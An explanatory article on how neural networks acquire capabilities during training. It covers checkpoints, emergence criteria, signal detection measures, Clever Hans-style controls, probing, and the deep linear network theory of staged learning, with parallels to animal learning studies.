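# How neural networks acquire capabilities during training, and which discriminations those capabilities rest on

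## Learning curves, checkpoints and discriminations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a piece of text. Training dynamics is the study of what happens during this process. Two of its questions are when a network becomes able to do a particular thing and which differences between inputs that ability rests on. Much AI research skips both questions because it begins with the finished network. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that this should change because a finished model is only one snapshot of a process. In their view, an explanation of its weights holds for that model only, while an explanation of the process could hold for every model it produces.

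### How training works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example of "I like my coffee with cream and", where a good model gives "sugar" a high probability. The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 on every prediction. The loss starts near this value in training because the starting weights are random.

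Gradient descent brings the number down. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew by a tiny amount. It then moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets how much the weights change. Current training methods also adjust the change for each weight separately. Each round of changes is called a step and uses a new batch of text.

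Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which compute how much information to draw from each earlier token, and a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's internal activity, or hidden states. Much of the evidence about what a model has learned comes from reading or altering them.

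A loss curve, which plots the loss against the number of training steps, is the most common picture of training, but it is coarse. According to ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, a language model's loss can go up because a batch contained gibberish, or because the model is developing something as basic as in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the text of the prompt. The curve alone does not show which cause is responsible. Each point is also an average over thousands of predictions, so a sudden gain on one kind of input can look like a gentle slope. Researchers therefore also draw more specific learning curves, which plot performance on a stimulus class (a set of inputs that share the property of interest) against the amount of training.

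Two training runs with identical code can produce different models. The seed, a number that fixes a run's random choices, determines the starting weights and often the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each and compared their answers on multiple-choice tests. Models of the same size mostly had similar accuracies, but their answers varied more, since two models can have the same score and get different questions right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between models that differed only in seed reached about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5.

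### Public checkpoints

Plotting a learning curve requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Most developers who publish a model publish only the final weights. The best-known exception is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of 16 models from the research group EleutherAI. The models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters (in practice, another word for weights) and were all trained on data in the same order. Each has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run covers about 300 billion. EleutherAI later added smaller models with 14 and 31 million parameters, and van der Wal and colleagues added about 7,000 more checkpoints from their runs with extra seeds.

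The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are newer and had far more training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with their intermediate checkpoints, data and code. The first stage of training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from that stage, from step 0 to step 1,413,814. Other groups have since released checkpoints too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with 16 billion parameters and public checkpoints from every major stage of training, including the reinforcement learning at the end.

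The spacing of checkpoints matters as much as their number, because a change can only be dated to the interval between two checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of changes around step 1,000, passed over several public suites for reasons like this. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. Pythia reaches step 1,000 after 2.1 billion tokens, so any change that early would be over by TinyLlama's first checkpoint.

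### Capabilities and emergence points

A capability is something a model can do reliably on new inputs of a stated kind under stated conditions. Its emergence point is the first checkpoint at which the model meets a stated criterion. The researcher chooses that criterion, and the choice affects which checkpoint counts as the emergence point.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, shows by how much. Billa trained small transformers on eight tasks, among them copying, sorting and multiplication, with a checkpoint every hundred steps early on. A task counted as acquired once accuracy had stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. Billa then tried a second criterion, based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer: the moment when this number had covered half the distance from its starting value to its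 final one. By that measure every task arrived 3 to 15 times earlier, when the models typically still got only 0 to 15% of the answers right. (Similar choices of metric lie behind a long dispute over benchmark scores.)

The choice of criterion can even change which of two events is counted as first. Billa also tracked the effective number of dimensions that a model's hidden states occupy, which falls sharply at the start of training and then recovers. In the model with 85 million parameters, the low point came before the model learned the harder tasks in 22% of cases by the halfway criterion and in 89% by the accuracy criterion. Billa prefers the accuracy criterion, which is reasonable because the models cannot yet do the task at the halfway mark. But a claim that some internal change comes before a capability means little unless the criterion is stated.

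Accuracy thresholds can also mislead when guessing scores well. In one of Billa's tasks, the model must output ODD or EVEN according to the number of ones in a row of binary digits. A model that always outputs ODD gets half of the rows right, so it can reach the 50% threshold without learning anything about parity. Something like this seems to have happened. On the middle level of difficulty, models of five sizes were already scoring between 42 and 49% at the last checkpoint before they passed, and the steps at which they passed follow no order of size (900, 900, 3,700, 2,500 and 600, from the smallest model to the largest). Guessing scores much lower on multi-digit arithmetic, so 50% is a meaningful threshold there. Billa's main result concerns those harder tasks, and it held for thresholds from 30 to 70%.

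A criterion tied to the model's own best score fails in another way. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) first dated a copying capability in the Pythia models by when its score reached half of each run's maximum, but switched to fixed thresholds after an outlier late in training made this definition unreliable in one suite. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) suspect that a weak model may also reach a given fraction of its own best score while it can still hardly do the task. Passing a threshold once also does not guarantee that the capability will last. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Howe found that the score of the attention pattern behind such copying fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

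The point in training at which a capability emerges also depends on the seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, counting a capability as present when the correct token was the model's most probable continuation of one particular prompt. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the emergence point varied widely across seeds. All ten models acquired the capability at 160 and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. A single run therefore gives only one of the possible emergence points and doesn't show how widely they vary.

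### Discrimination and bias

The model that always outputs ODD scores 50% without distinguishing odd rows from even ones. It lacks what psychologists call a discrimination, which is a difference in response, outward or internal, to two classes of input. Any capability that requires different answers to different inputs rests on at least one discrimination, but a score depends on both the discrimination and the responder's general leaning towards one answer.

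Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose a responder should answer yes to class A and no to class B. Each input produces some amount of internal evidence for A, and the amounts vary, so that the two classes form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The responder answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, which psychologists call its criterion. The hit rate is the share of A inputs that get a yes. The false-alarm rate is the share of B inputs that get a yes. Then

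d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z of 50% is 0, and z of 84% is about 1. If the bell-curve assumption holds, d-prime is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. At 0 the curves coincide and the responder cannot tell the classes apart.

Take a d-prime of 1 and a cut-off exactly midway between the peaks. The responder has no bias. It answers yes to 69% of the A inputs and to 31% of the B inputs, so it is right 69% of the time on either class. Now make it more reluctant to answer yes by moving the cut-off up one unit:

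| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, classes equally common | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the peaks | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 |
| One unit higher | 31% | 7% | 62% | −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1 |

Accuracy has dropped by seven points although the responder separates the classes exactly as well as before. Conversely, a model's accuracy can rise from 62 to 69% between two checkpoints only because the model lost a bias, and an unwary reader of the learning curve will mistake the rise for a new capability. Language models do develop such biases during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the Pythia models swung suddenly towards male words between steps 100 and 1,000 in a test that offered a male and a female option.

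Another measure, AUROC, does not depend on a single cut-off. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn member of class A has a higher score than a randomly drawn member of class B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Both rows of the table correspond to an AUROC of 0.76. Computing AUROC requires a graded score for each input, such as a probability, whereas d-prime needs only counts of yes and no but relies on the bell-curve assumption.

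### Clever Hans and the controls

A high d-prime does not identify which difference between the classes the responder used. The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten began to exhibit to the German public in 1904. According to the Center for Inquiry (2013), Hans answered "What is three times four?" by tapping his hoof twelve times, and could spell out words by tapping a set number of times for each letter. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated and published the results as a book in 1907. His *Clever Hans* has separate chapters on experiments with the horse and on laboratory tests.

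The Hinternet's *Horse Sense* recounts that Pfungst varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, a modern retelling, reports that Hans was 89% correct when von Osten knew the answer and was in view, and 6% correct when von Osten did not know it. Hans was watching von Osten, who unconsciously changed his posture and expression slightly as the taps approached the right number.

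Hans discriminated sharply between a questioner who had made the small movement and one who had not. At every public performance, the movement was confounded with the number of taps, because the questioner made it when Hans reached the correct number. No quantity of correct answers under those conditions could have shown which of the two he was responding to. Hans was reliable with an informed questioner in view, and the definition of a capability includes the words "under stated conditions" to account for cases like this.

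Pfungst solved this problem by crossing the confound with the property of interest, so that each occurred without the other. The same method works for language models. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", but a model could also score well on simpler sentences by matching the verb to the nearest noun. A crossed test uses all four combinations of "key" or "keys" with "cabinet" or "cabinets". A model that follows the nearest noun will be right whenever the two nouns agree in number and wrong whenever they differ. Its overall accuracy of 50% doesn't reveal this pattern, but its accuracy on each combination does.

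A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the property under test, such as the same sentence with "are" and with "is". If the model gives the two different probabilities, sentence length, topic and the other words cannot explain the difference. But the experimenter may have overlooked another difference between the versions, such as one verb form being more common than the other. Minimal pairs therefore work best in crossed sets, where each verb form is correct in half of the pairs.

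Testing a model on problems it has not seen helps distinguish learning from memorization. Billa's easiest addition task uses single digits, which allows only a hundred different problems. At the batch size in that study, a model has trained on each of them about 27 times by step 1,000, so a perfect score could reflect either addition or memorized answers. There are 810,000 problems that add two three-digit numbers, and training had covered at most about 20,000 of them by step 7,500, when the smallest model passed the criterion, so nearly every test item was new to the model.

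Controls of this sort can also show that an ability is real. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew more than 200 words, by placing objects in a room next to the one where his owner waited. With nobody beside the objects to give a cue, Rico fetched the right one 37 times out of 40.

### Probes and causal tests

Behavioural experiments can only detect distinctions that affect a model's output, but a model might also internally represent distinctions that do not. To look for these, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the class of an input from the model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the hidden states carry information about the class.

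Billa trained probes to read off the correct next token at checkpoints where the models still failed. In one instance, the smallest model copied none of the five-digit test strings correctly, while a probe picked the right token 81% of the time. Part of this gap comes from scoring, because the model had to get all five digits right, whereas the probe got credit for each token. Accuracy of 81% on each of five independent tokens would produce a perfect string only 35% of the time, though that is still well above the model's zero.

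A deeper problem is that the probe itself learns. On some tasks, Billa's probes did well even on a model with random weights, because the hidden states preserve the structure of the input and the probe can learn the rest. To address this, van der Wal and colleagues penalise complicated probes and compare each result with a probe trained on the untrained model from step 0. A rise above that baseline is good evidence that training has made the distinction easier to read, but not evidence that the model uses it. A failed probe proves little, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

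To test whether a model uses a distinction, researchers change its internal activity or weights and see whether its behaviour changes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ran this kind of causal test on all 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, using ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Trott, one of the researchers, explains that some attention heads began to draw on the deciding word, such as "marinated", at about the time the model began to separate the two senses. This timing is only suggestive, because many things change at once in early training, so the researchers disabled those heads at each checkpoint and compared the effect with that of disabling randomly chosen heads. Disabling the target heads did more harm overall, but did none at the earliest checkpoints, before the capability existed.

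Baherwani and colleagues recorded the attention patterns at the first checkpoint that had a capability and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. Imposing the patterns of 16 heads closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in time, although the researchers had picked those heads for their effect on the same prompt.

If performance drops when a part is removed, that is evidence that the model relied on it in some way. If performance recovers when a part is inserted, that is evidence that the part was enough to make up the deficit, given everything else already in place. Both results can mislead. In larger models several heads do similar work, so disabling one changes little even if the model normally uses it. An intervention can also push the internal activity into states that never occur in normal use, and then a drop in performance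 reflects general damage.

A causal test also doesn't establish which property of the input a component responds to. When Trott and his co-author changed the position and part of speech of the disambiguating word, the attention heads they had found in small models often stopped attending to it. Trott suggests that these heads may simply attend to the previous word, which in a phrase like "marinated lamb" happens to be the disambiguating one. The changes affected heads in larger models less.

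## How a simple network learns broad categories before narrow ones

Researchers can calculate which distinctions a deep linear network, a simple network that only multiplies and adds, will learn and when. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved the training equations for this kind of network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They wanted to explain why children generally distinguish broad categories, such as animate and inanimate things, before they make finer distinctions within them, a pattern called progressive differentiation.

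### The task

The network receives the identity of an item and has to output the item's properties. One of the data sets in the study has four items and seven properties:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

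Each item has its own input unit, which is 1 when that item is presented and 0 otherwise, so the inputs for the canary and the salmon are no more alike than those for any other two items. If the network comes to treat them alike, it must be because of the properties they share. Photographs would introduce a confound, because animals also look more like each other than like plants.

A first weight matrix, W1, turns the input into activity in a hidden layer, and a second, W2, turns that activity into seven outputs:

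output = W2 × W1 × input

Training reduces the squared difference between the outputs and the entries in the table. A shallow network with a single matrix could compute the same function, because the product of two matrices is a matrix, but adding the second matrix greatly changes how the network learns.

### Splitting the table into components

The timing depends on the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of simpler components. Each component has a pattern over the items, a pattern over the properties, and a strength s (its singular value) that measures how much of the table the component accounts for. The item patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the property patterns.

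One component of this table contrasts animals with plants. Its item pattern is +½ for canary and salmon and −½ for oak and rose. To find the matching property pattern, add up these numbers over the items that have each property. Grow gets ½ + ½ − ½ − ½ = 0, move gets 1 and roots gets −1. Fly and swim get ½ each, and bark and petals get −½ each. The strength is the length of this list of seven numbers:

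s = √(0² + 1² + 1² + 4 × ½²) = √3 ≈ 1.73

Another component covers what all the items share. Its item pattern is +½ for every item, so grow gets 2, move and roots get 1 each, and the other four properties get ½ each. Its strength is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = √7 ≈ 2.65. The canary–salmon component has 1/√2 for canary, −1/√2 for salmon and 0 for both plants. Only fly and swim differ between the two animals, so its strength is √(½ + ½) = 1. The oak–rose component works the same way, and its strength is also 1.

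### A learning curve for each component

Let a be the strength that the network has given to a component so far, which starts near 0 and ends at s. A component has to pass through both matrices, so a is the product of two factors, c in the first matrix and d in the second. Gradient descent changes each factor in proportion to the other factor and to the strength still missing:

τ × dc/dt = d × (s − cd)

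τ × dd/dt = c × (s − cd)

Here τ sets the time scale. In this example it is 1 divided by the learning rate, counted in passes through the four items, so a learning rate of 0.001 makes τ equal to 1,000 passes. If both factors start small they stay roughly equal, and their product a = cd then follows

τ × da/dt = 2a × (s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, fastest when a is half of s, and slow again as a approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, where a₀ is the starting value:

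a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Rearranging it for t gives the time from a small start ε to within ε of full strength:

t = (τ/2s) × ln((s − ε)²/ε²) ≈ (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

In the shallow network there is no second factor to hold growth back. Its strength b follows τ × db/dt = s − b, so it grows fastest at the very beginning and then levels off along an exponential curve. The time to come within ε of s is about τ × ln(s/ε), without the division by s. With ε = 0.01, the two networks compare as follows:

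| Component | s | ln(s/ε) | Deep network: ln(s/ε) ÷ s | Shallow network: ln(s/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all items | 2.65 | 5.58 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animal–plant | 1.73 | 5.15 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary–salmon and oak–rose | 1 | 4.61 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

The deep network learns the strong components first. The shallow network brings every component to half its final strength at the same time, 0.69τ. If we instead count a component as learned once it is within a fixed distance ε of its final strength, the shallow network learns the weak components slightly earlier, but only because they have less far to go.

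Smaller starting weights make the stages in the deep network more distinct. The animal–plant component takes about 1.3τ to rise from 10% to 90% of its strength, regardless of its starting strength. Dividing that starting strength by 100 delays the rise by another 1.3τ. As the starting weights approach zero, so does the rise's share of the total time, and the learning curve approaches a step.

### Scores and false beliefs between the stages

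The first component the network learns does not distinguish between items. With this component alone, the network would produce the same outputs for a canary as for a rose. Each output would be the average of that property over the four items, which is 1 for grow, ½ for move and roots, and ¼ for the rest. Learning this component still removes 7/12 of the squared error. If outputs above ½ count as yes, the network would get 20 of the 28 item-and-property pairs right (71%).

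Adding the animal–plant component makes the outputs for move and roots correct, but canary and salmon still get identical outputs, with ½ for both fly and swim. The canary–salmon component then raises fly to 1 and lowers swim to 0 for the canary, and does the reverse for the salmon. Because the network's outputs are exactly the sum of the components, we can test this component's causal role by subtracting it from the fully trained network. The fly and swim outputs for both animals then return to ½, while all other outputs stay correct.

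The intermediate stage also produces a false belief. The final output for "salmon can fly" is 0, but it is the sum of +¼ from the shared component, +¼ from the animal–plant component and −½ from the canary–salmon component. The positive parts arrive first. With a starting strength of 0.01, the formula gives:

| Time | Shared component | Animal–plant | Canary–salmon | Output for "salmon can fly" |
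|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 43% learned | 16% learned | 7% learned | 0.11 |
| 2τ | 99% | 86% | 36% | 0.28 |
| 3τ | 100% | 99% | 80% | 0.10 |
| 5τ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

The output peaks at about 0.30, near 1.8τ. A starting strength of 0.0001 separates the stages more and raises the peak to 0.43. No training example paired salmon with flying. The network has learned that salmon are animals and that some animals fly, but not yet which ones. Its total error falls throughout, so the loss curve shows steady improvement even while this answer gets worse. Saxe and colleagues prove that in a shallow network every output moves steadily towards its final value, so such errors never appear.

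### Comparison with larger simulations and with children

The theory grew out of simulations from 2004, in which Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a multilayer network with nonlinear units to predict the properties of plants and animals. The network's hidden states separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The linear theory produces a very similar diagram of hidden states moving apart. The resemblance is qualitative, but it suggests that the nonlinear units did not cause the staged learning.

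The network also learns broad categories first when the data are randomly generated rather than made by hand. Saxe and colleagues analysed data in which each property starts as a random yes or no at the root of a family tree and has a small chance of flipping along every branch, so close relatives share more properties. In such data the strengths fall with each level down the tree, so a deep linear network has to learn the levels from the top down.

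Children make similar errors. Some believe for a time that worms have bones, which they cannot have learned from experience with worms. The theory's simple explanation is that they have learned what is typical of animals but not yet how worms differ. Other mechanisms could produce the same mistake, though, and the theory matches only the pattern of children's errors, since nobody has measured the strengths in a child's experience and used them to predict the ages at which they make these errors.

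People learn names at an intermediate level, such as "bird", faster than the broader "animal" or the narrower "robin", which seems to contradict the broad-to-narrow order. Saxe and colleagues reply that naming studies test older children than studies of early categories do, and that some names are more frequent. They also show that the intermediate level can have the greatest strength if its categories differ enough from each other.

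So far the network has been tested only on its memory of item-property pairs from its training data. The theory also covers one kind of generalization. Suppose the network learns that the canary has some new property, and that only the weights from the hidden layer to the new output change. How strongly it extends the property to another item then depends on how similar the two items' hidden states are. In the four-item example, a network that learns the new fact at time 1τ assigns the property a value of 0.82 for the salmon and 0.56 for the oak. If it learns the fact at 2τ, the values are 0.71 and 0.24, and at the end of training they are 0.37 and 0.14. Children's generalizations narrow in a similar way. Younger children extend a fact such as "a canary is warm-blooded" to more distant relatives than older children do.

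### Strength and breadth

Broad distinctions come first only because they are usually stronger. If every item in the table had 100 properties of its own instead of one, the strengths would be √102 for animal–plant and √100 for canary–salmon, and the network would learn the two at almost the same time. Strength also determines when the network learns distinctions that cut across the family tree, such as male–female, which groups together items from distant branches.

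A category can even be too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues studied categories hidden in a large random table, where a property occurs with probability p for members of the category and with probability q elsewhere. How well the network recovers the category depends on a single quantity, its coherence:

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × (category items × category properties) / √(all items × all properties)

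If a category's coherence C is 1 or less, the network does not find it. For example, in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties with p = 60% and q = 20%, the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties then has a coherence of 1,600/1,265 ≈ 1.26, so the network finds it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of only 0.71, so the network cannot distinguish it from noise, however long training lasts.

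### Assumptions

The exact solution requires small starting weights, roughly balanced between the two matrices, and a low learning rate. It also requires uncorrelated inputs. Each item can have its own input unit, but any set of input patterns of equal size and at right angles to one another gives the same timing. Real inputs such as images or words do not meet this requirement.

The formula's most serious restriction is that it assumes linear units. A deep linear network can only compute what a single matrix could, so it can't learn the parity task from Billa's experiments or any response that depends on context. The formula can therefore explain the order in which a network learns distinctions only where a linear network could learn them too.

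The staged order also depends on the training method. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Muon, a newer method, evens out the size of weight changes in different directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that a simplified version of Muon removes the staged order in deep linear networks and in a simplified form of attention.

### From one plateau to the next

The theory is easier to extend to other networks if we picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every position is a setting of the weights. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where the ground is level but falls away in some directions. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle point because the slope is almost zero, and speeds up again on the way down. The deep linear network starts near the saddle point where all weights are zero and passes close to another each time it has learned some components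 but not the next. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A learner that progresses this way can seem to try one strategy after another, but Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025) point out in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks* that networks behave this way without any explicit notion of a strategy.

The order of learning is a case of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to favour simple functions over complex ones. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier explained most of what a nonlinear network had learned early in training. But *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that "simple" has several distinct meanings. In one line of work, a function is simple if it varies slowly with its input.

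Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, define a simple function as one that a network can compute with few units. A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head, depending on the network. Suppose a small network has reached its best solution. Copying one of its units and splitting that unit's outgoing weight between the two copies gives a larger network that computes the same function, and the slopes of its loss are still zero. The best solutions of small networks therefore reappear as level points, usually saddle points, in the loss landscapes of larger ones. Two units with identical weights also receive identical changes during training and stay identical, so a wide network can go on behaving like a narrow one. Training from small weights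 can then lead from one such point to the next, with the network effectively using one or a few more units each time.

Zhang and colleagues found that the stages in linear networks come from the data, because strong components grow faster than weak ones across all units, while the stages in a simplified, linear form of attention come from the starting weights. In linear attention, each head's growth resembles dv/dt = v², so a head that starts slightly larger pulls far ahead. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Under the exponential growth of the linear network, it would be at 0.9.

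The two causes lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Making all the strengths equal removes every plateau but the first in a linear network, but only shortens the plateaus in linear attention. Adding units hardly affects a linear network, while adding heads speeds up linear attention because the largest starting values then lie closer together. But the data still matter in attention. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a simplified model in which the heads become active one at a time, each learning the strongest remaining feature.

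The theory also predicts that large random starting weights generally prevent learning in stages. Networks of tanh units, whose response flattens out for large inputs, probably don't learn in stages either, because they do not stay in the configurations that imitate a narrower network. Zhang and colleagues analysed the course of training only for two-layer networks, and partly heuristically, but their simulations of deeper networks often showed the same stages. Bantzis et al. (2026) studied deep networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, they prove results about how training leaves the first saddle point and suggest that a sequence of others follows.

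A simple feature can be the wrong one to learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a description of the function and the length of a description of the errors it leaves. With little data, a simple shortcut that happens to fit the examples gives the shortest total. A more complex feature gives a shorter total only once there is enough data that its better predictions save more length than its own description adds. In the paper's experiments, neural networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. This result concerns the amount of data rather than the time spent training, but it bears on the Clever Hans problem, because a network with too little data may learn a confound just because it is easier to describe.

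### Sentences instead of tables

Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, brought the theory closer to language models. They turned a table of eight plants and animals into 92 short sentences such as "robin has wings" and trained a minimal transformer, with a single attention head, to predict the last word. At first the model relied almost entirely on the middle word. After "can", it predicted things that living beings can do, in proportion to how often each occurred, whichever item came before. These predictions did not yet distinguish a robin from an oak, so they resemble the shared component of the linear network.

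The model then began to use the item, and the remaining components emerged in order of strength. Plants separated from animals first, then trees from flowers, then the oak from the pine. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves, and the model's probability for "leaves" after "pine has" rose at first, then started to fall as the component that separates the two trees began to grow. The formula for linear networks does not strictly apply to this model, which has nonlinear parts, more weight matrices and a different loss. Stronger components still rose earlier and more steeply, as they do in linear networks.

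One component reflected a contrast between red and yellow that recurred in three pairs of items, rather than a category. It was stronger than the distinction between oak and pine, so even in this small data set the family tree predicted the order of learning only approximately.

Jones and McClelland also compared the vectors their model had learned for the eight items with those in ten publicly available language models. The similarities between items correlated at 0.73 on average. This is evidence that the models arrive at similar relations between the words, although eight items make only 28 pairs. It doesn't show that they learn those relations in the same order, because the language models had already finished training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) provides more direct evidence about order. In a simplified version of TinyStories, a collection of short stories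 in plain language, combining a few strong components picked out broad classes such as verbs, and adding weaker components divided these classes into finer groups. The broader classes also emerged faster in training. Ordinary text contains far more distinctions, and the sum of many S-shaped curves can look smooth, so finding the order in which large language models acquire skills requires testing their checkpoints.

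## Sudden learning hidden in averaged curves

The average of many learning curves can rise steadily even if every one of them jumps. Psychologists studying animals ran into this problem long before language models existed, and found that some methods for uncovering jumps can produce false ones.

### Ten jumps and a steady average

Take a test of ten items with two possible answers each. A model guesses on an item, scoring 50% over repeated attempts, until it suddenly masters the item and scores 100% from then on. It masters one item every 1,000 steps. Each jump adds 50 points to one item's score and therefore 5 points to the average. Now compare a model that improves on all ten items together, a little at a time:

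| Training step | Sudden learner: items at 100% | Sudden learner: items at 50% | Gradual learner: every item | Average for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 7 | 65% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 5 | 75% | 75% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The two models have the same average score, so a researcher can tell them apart only by comparing scores on individual items, and only after testing each item enough times. At step 5,000, with twenty variants of each item, the sudden learner would score 20 out of 20 on five items and around 10 on the other five. The gradual learner would score around 15 on every item, with a 0.3% chance of a perfect score on any given item. Testing each item once would not distinguish the models, because both would average 7.5 correct answers out of ten.

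Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy at widely varying times. Their average accuracy rose smoothly, even though no learner improved gradually. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, point out that researchers often plot one average score per training session, which also hides any jump within a session.

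### An old dispute about discrimination learning

In a typical discrimination experiment, a rat chooses between two paths, and a cue such as a light or a hurdle marks the one that leads to food. Rats often score about 50% for many trials before they improve. On the trial-and-error account, their early choices are haphazard and rewards gradually strengthen the right response. Karl Lashley, who had trained several hundred animals on such problems, instead had the impression that rats often followed some other rule before solving the problem, such as always going to the same side. He suspected that they then formed the right association very quickly.

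Lashley had no objective way to record this. Krechevsky looked for one in *Hypothesis versus chance in the pre-solution period in sensory discrimination-learning*, using rats that were learning to respond to a hurdle. He concluded that a rat tries one systematic solution after another until it finds the correct one. A rat that always goes left scores about 50%, like a model that always outputs ODD in Billa's parity task, but sorting the rat's choices by side reveals its rule.

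Kenneth Spence defended the gradual account in *Gradual versus sudden solution of discrimination problems by chimpanzees* (1938). He described learning as a slow increase in the strength of the rewarded cue relative to the unrewarded one. The animal solves the problem once this difference outweighs every other influence on its choice, such as a preference for one of the food boxes. Spence had not yet applied the theory to sudden solutions, but he argued that they did not refute it.

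A gradual process could produce a sudden jump in performance. Suppose a chimpanzee's preference for the left box is worth 10 units of strength, and every reward adds 1 unit to the correct cue's advantage. If the chimpanzee always takes the stronger option, it chooses the left box and scores 50% until the advantage passes 10. From then on it follows the cue and scores 100%. The score jumps even though each reward added the same amount to the cue's advantage, so a sudden change in behaviour does not by itself show that the learning behind it was sudden.

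The dispute continued for decades. According to the course notes *Attention & Categorization*, Sutherland and Mackintosh later built a theory of attention on Krechevsky's idea, in contrast to the account of Spence and Clark Hull.

### Curves for individual animals

In a 2004 PNAS paper, Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam re-examined data on pigeons pecking at a lit key, rabbits and rats blinking at a signal, rats putting their heads into a food hopper, rats in a plus-shaped maze and mice in a water maze. The group curves rose gradually, but the curves of individual animals were often close to a step. The researchers suggested that an animal gathers evidence about when food will come and starts responding once the evidence passes a threshold.

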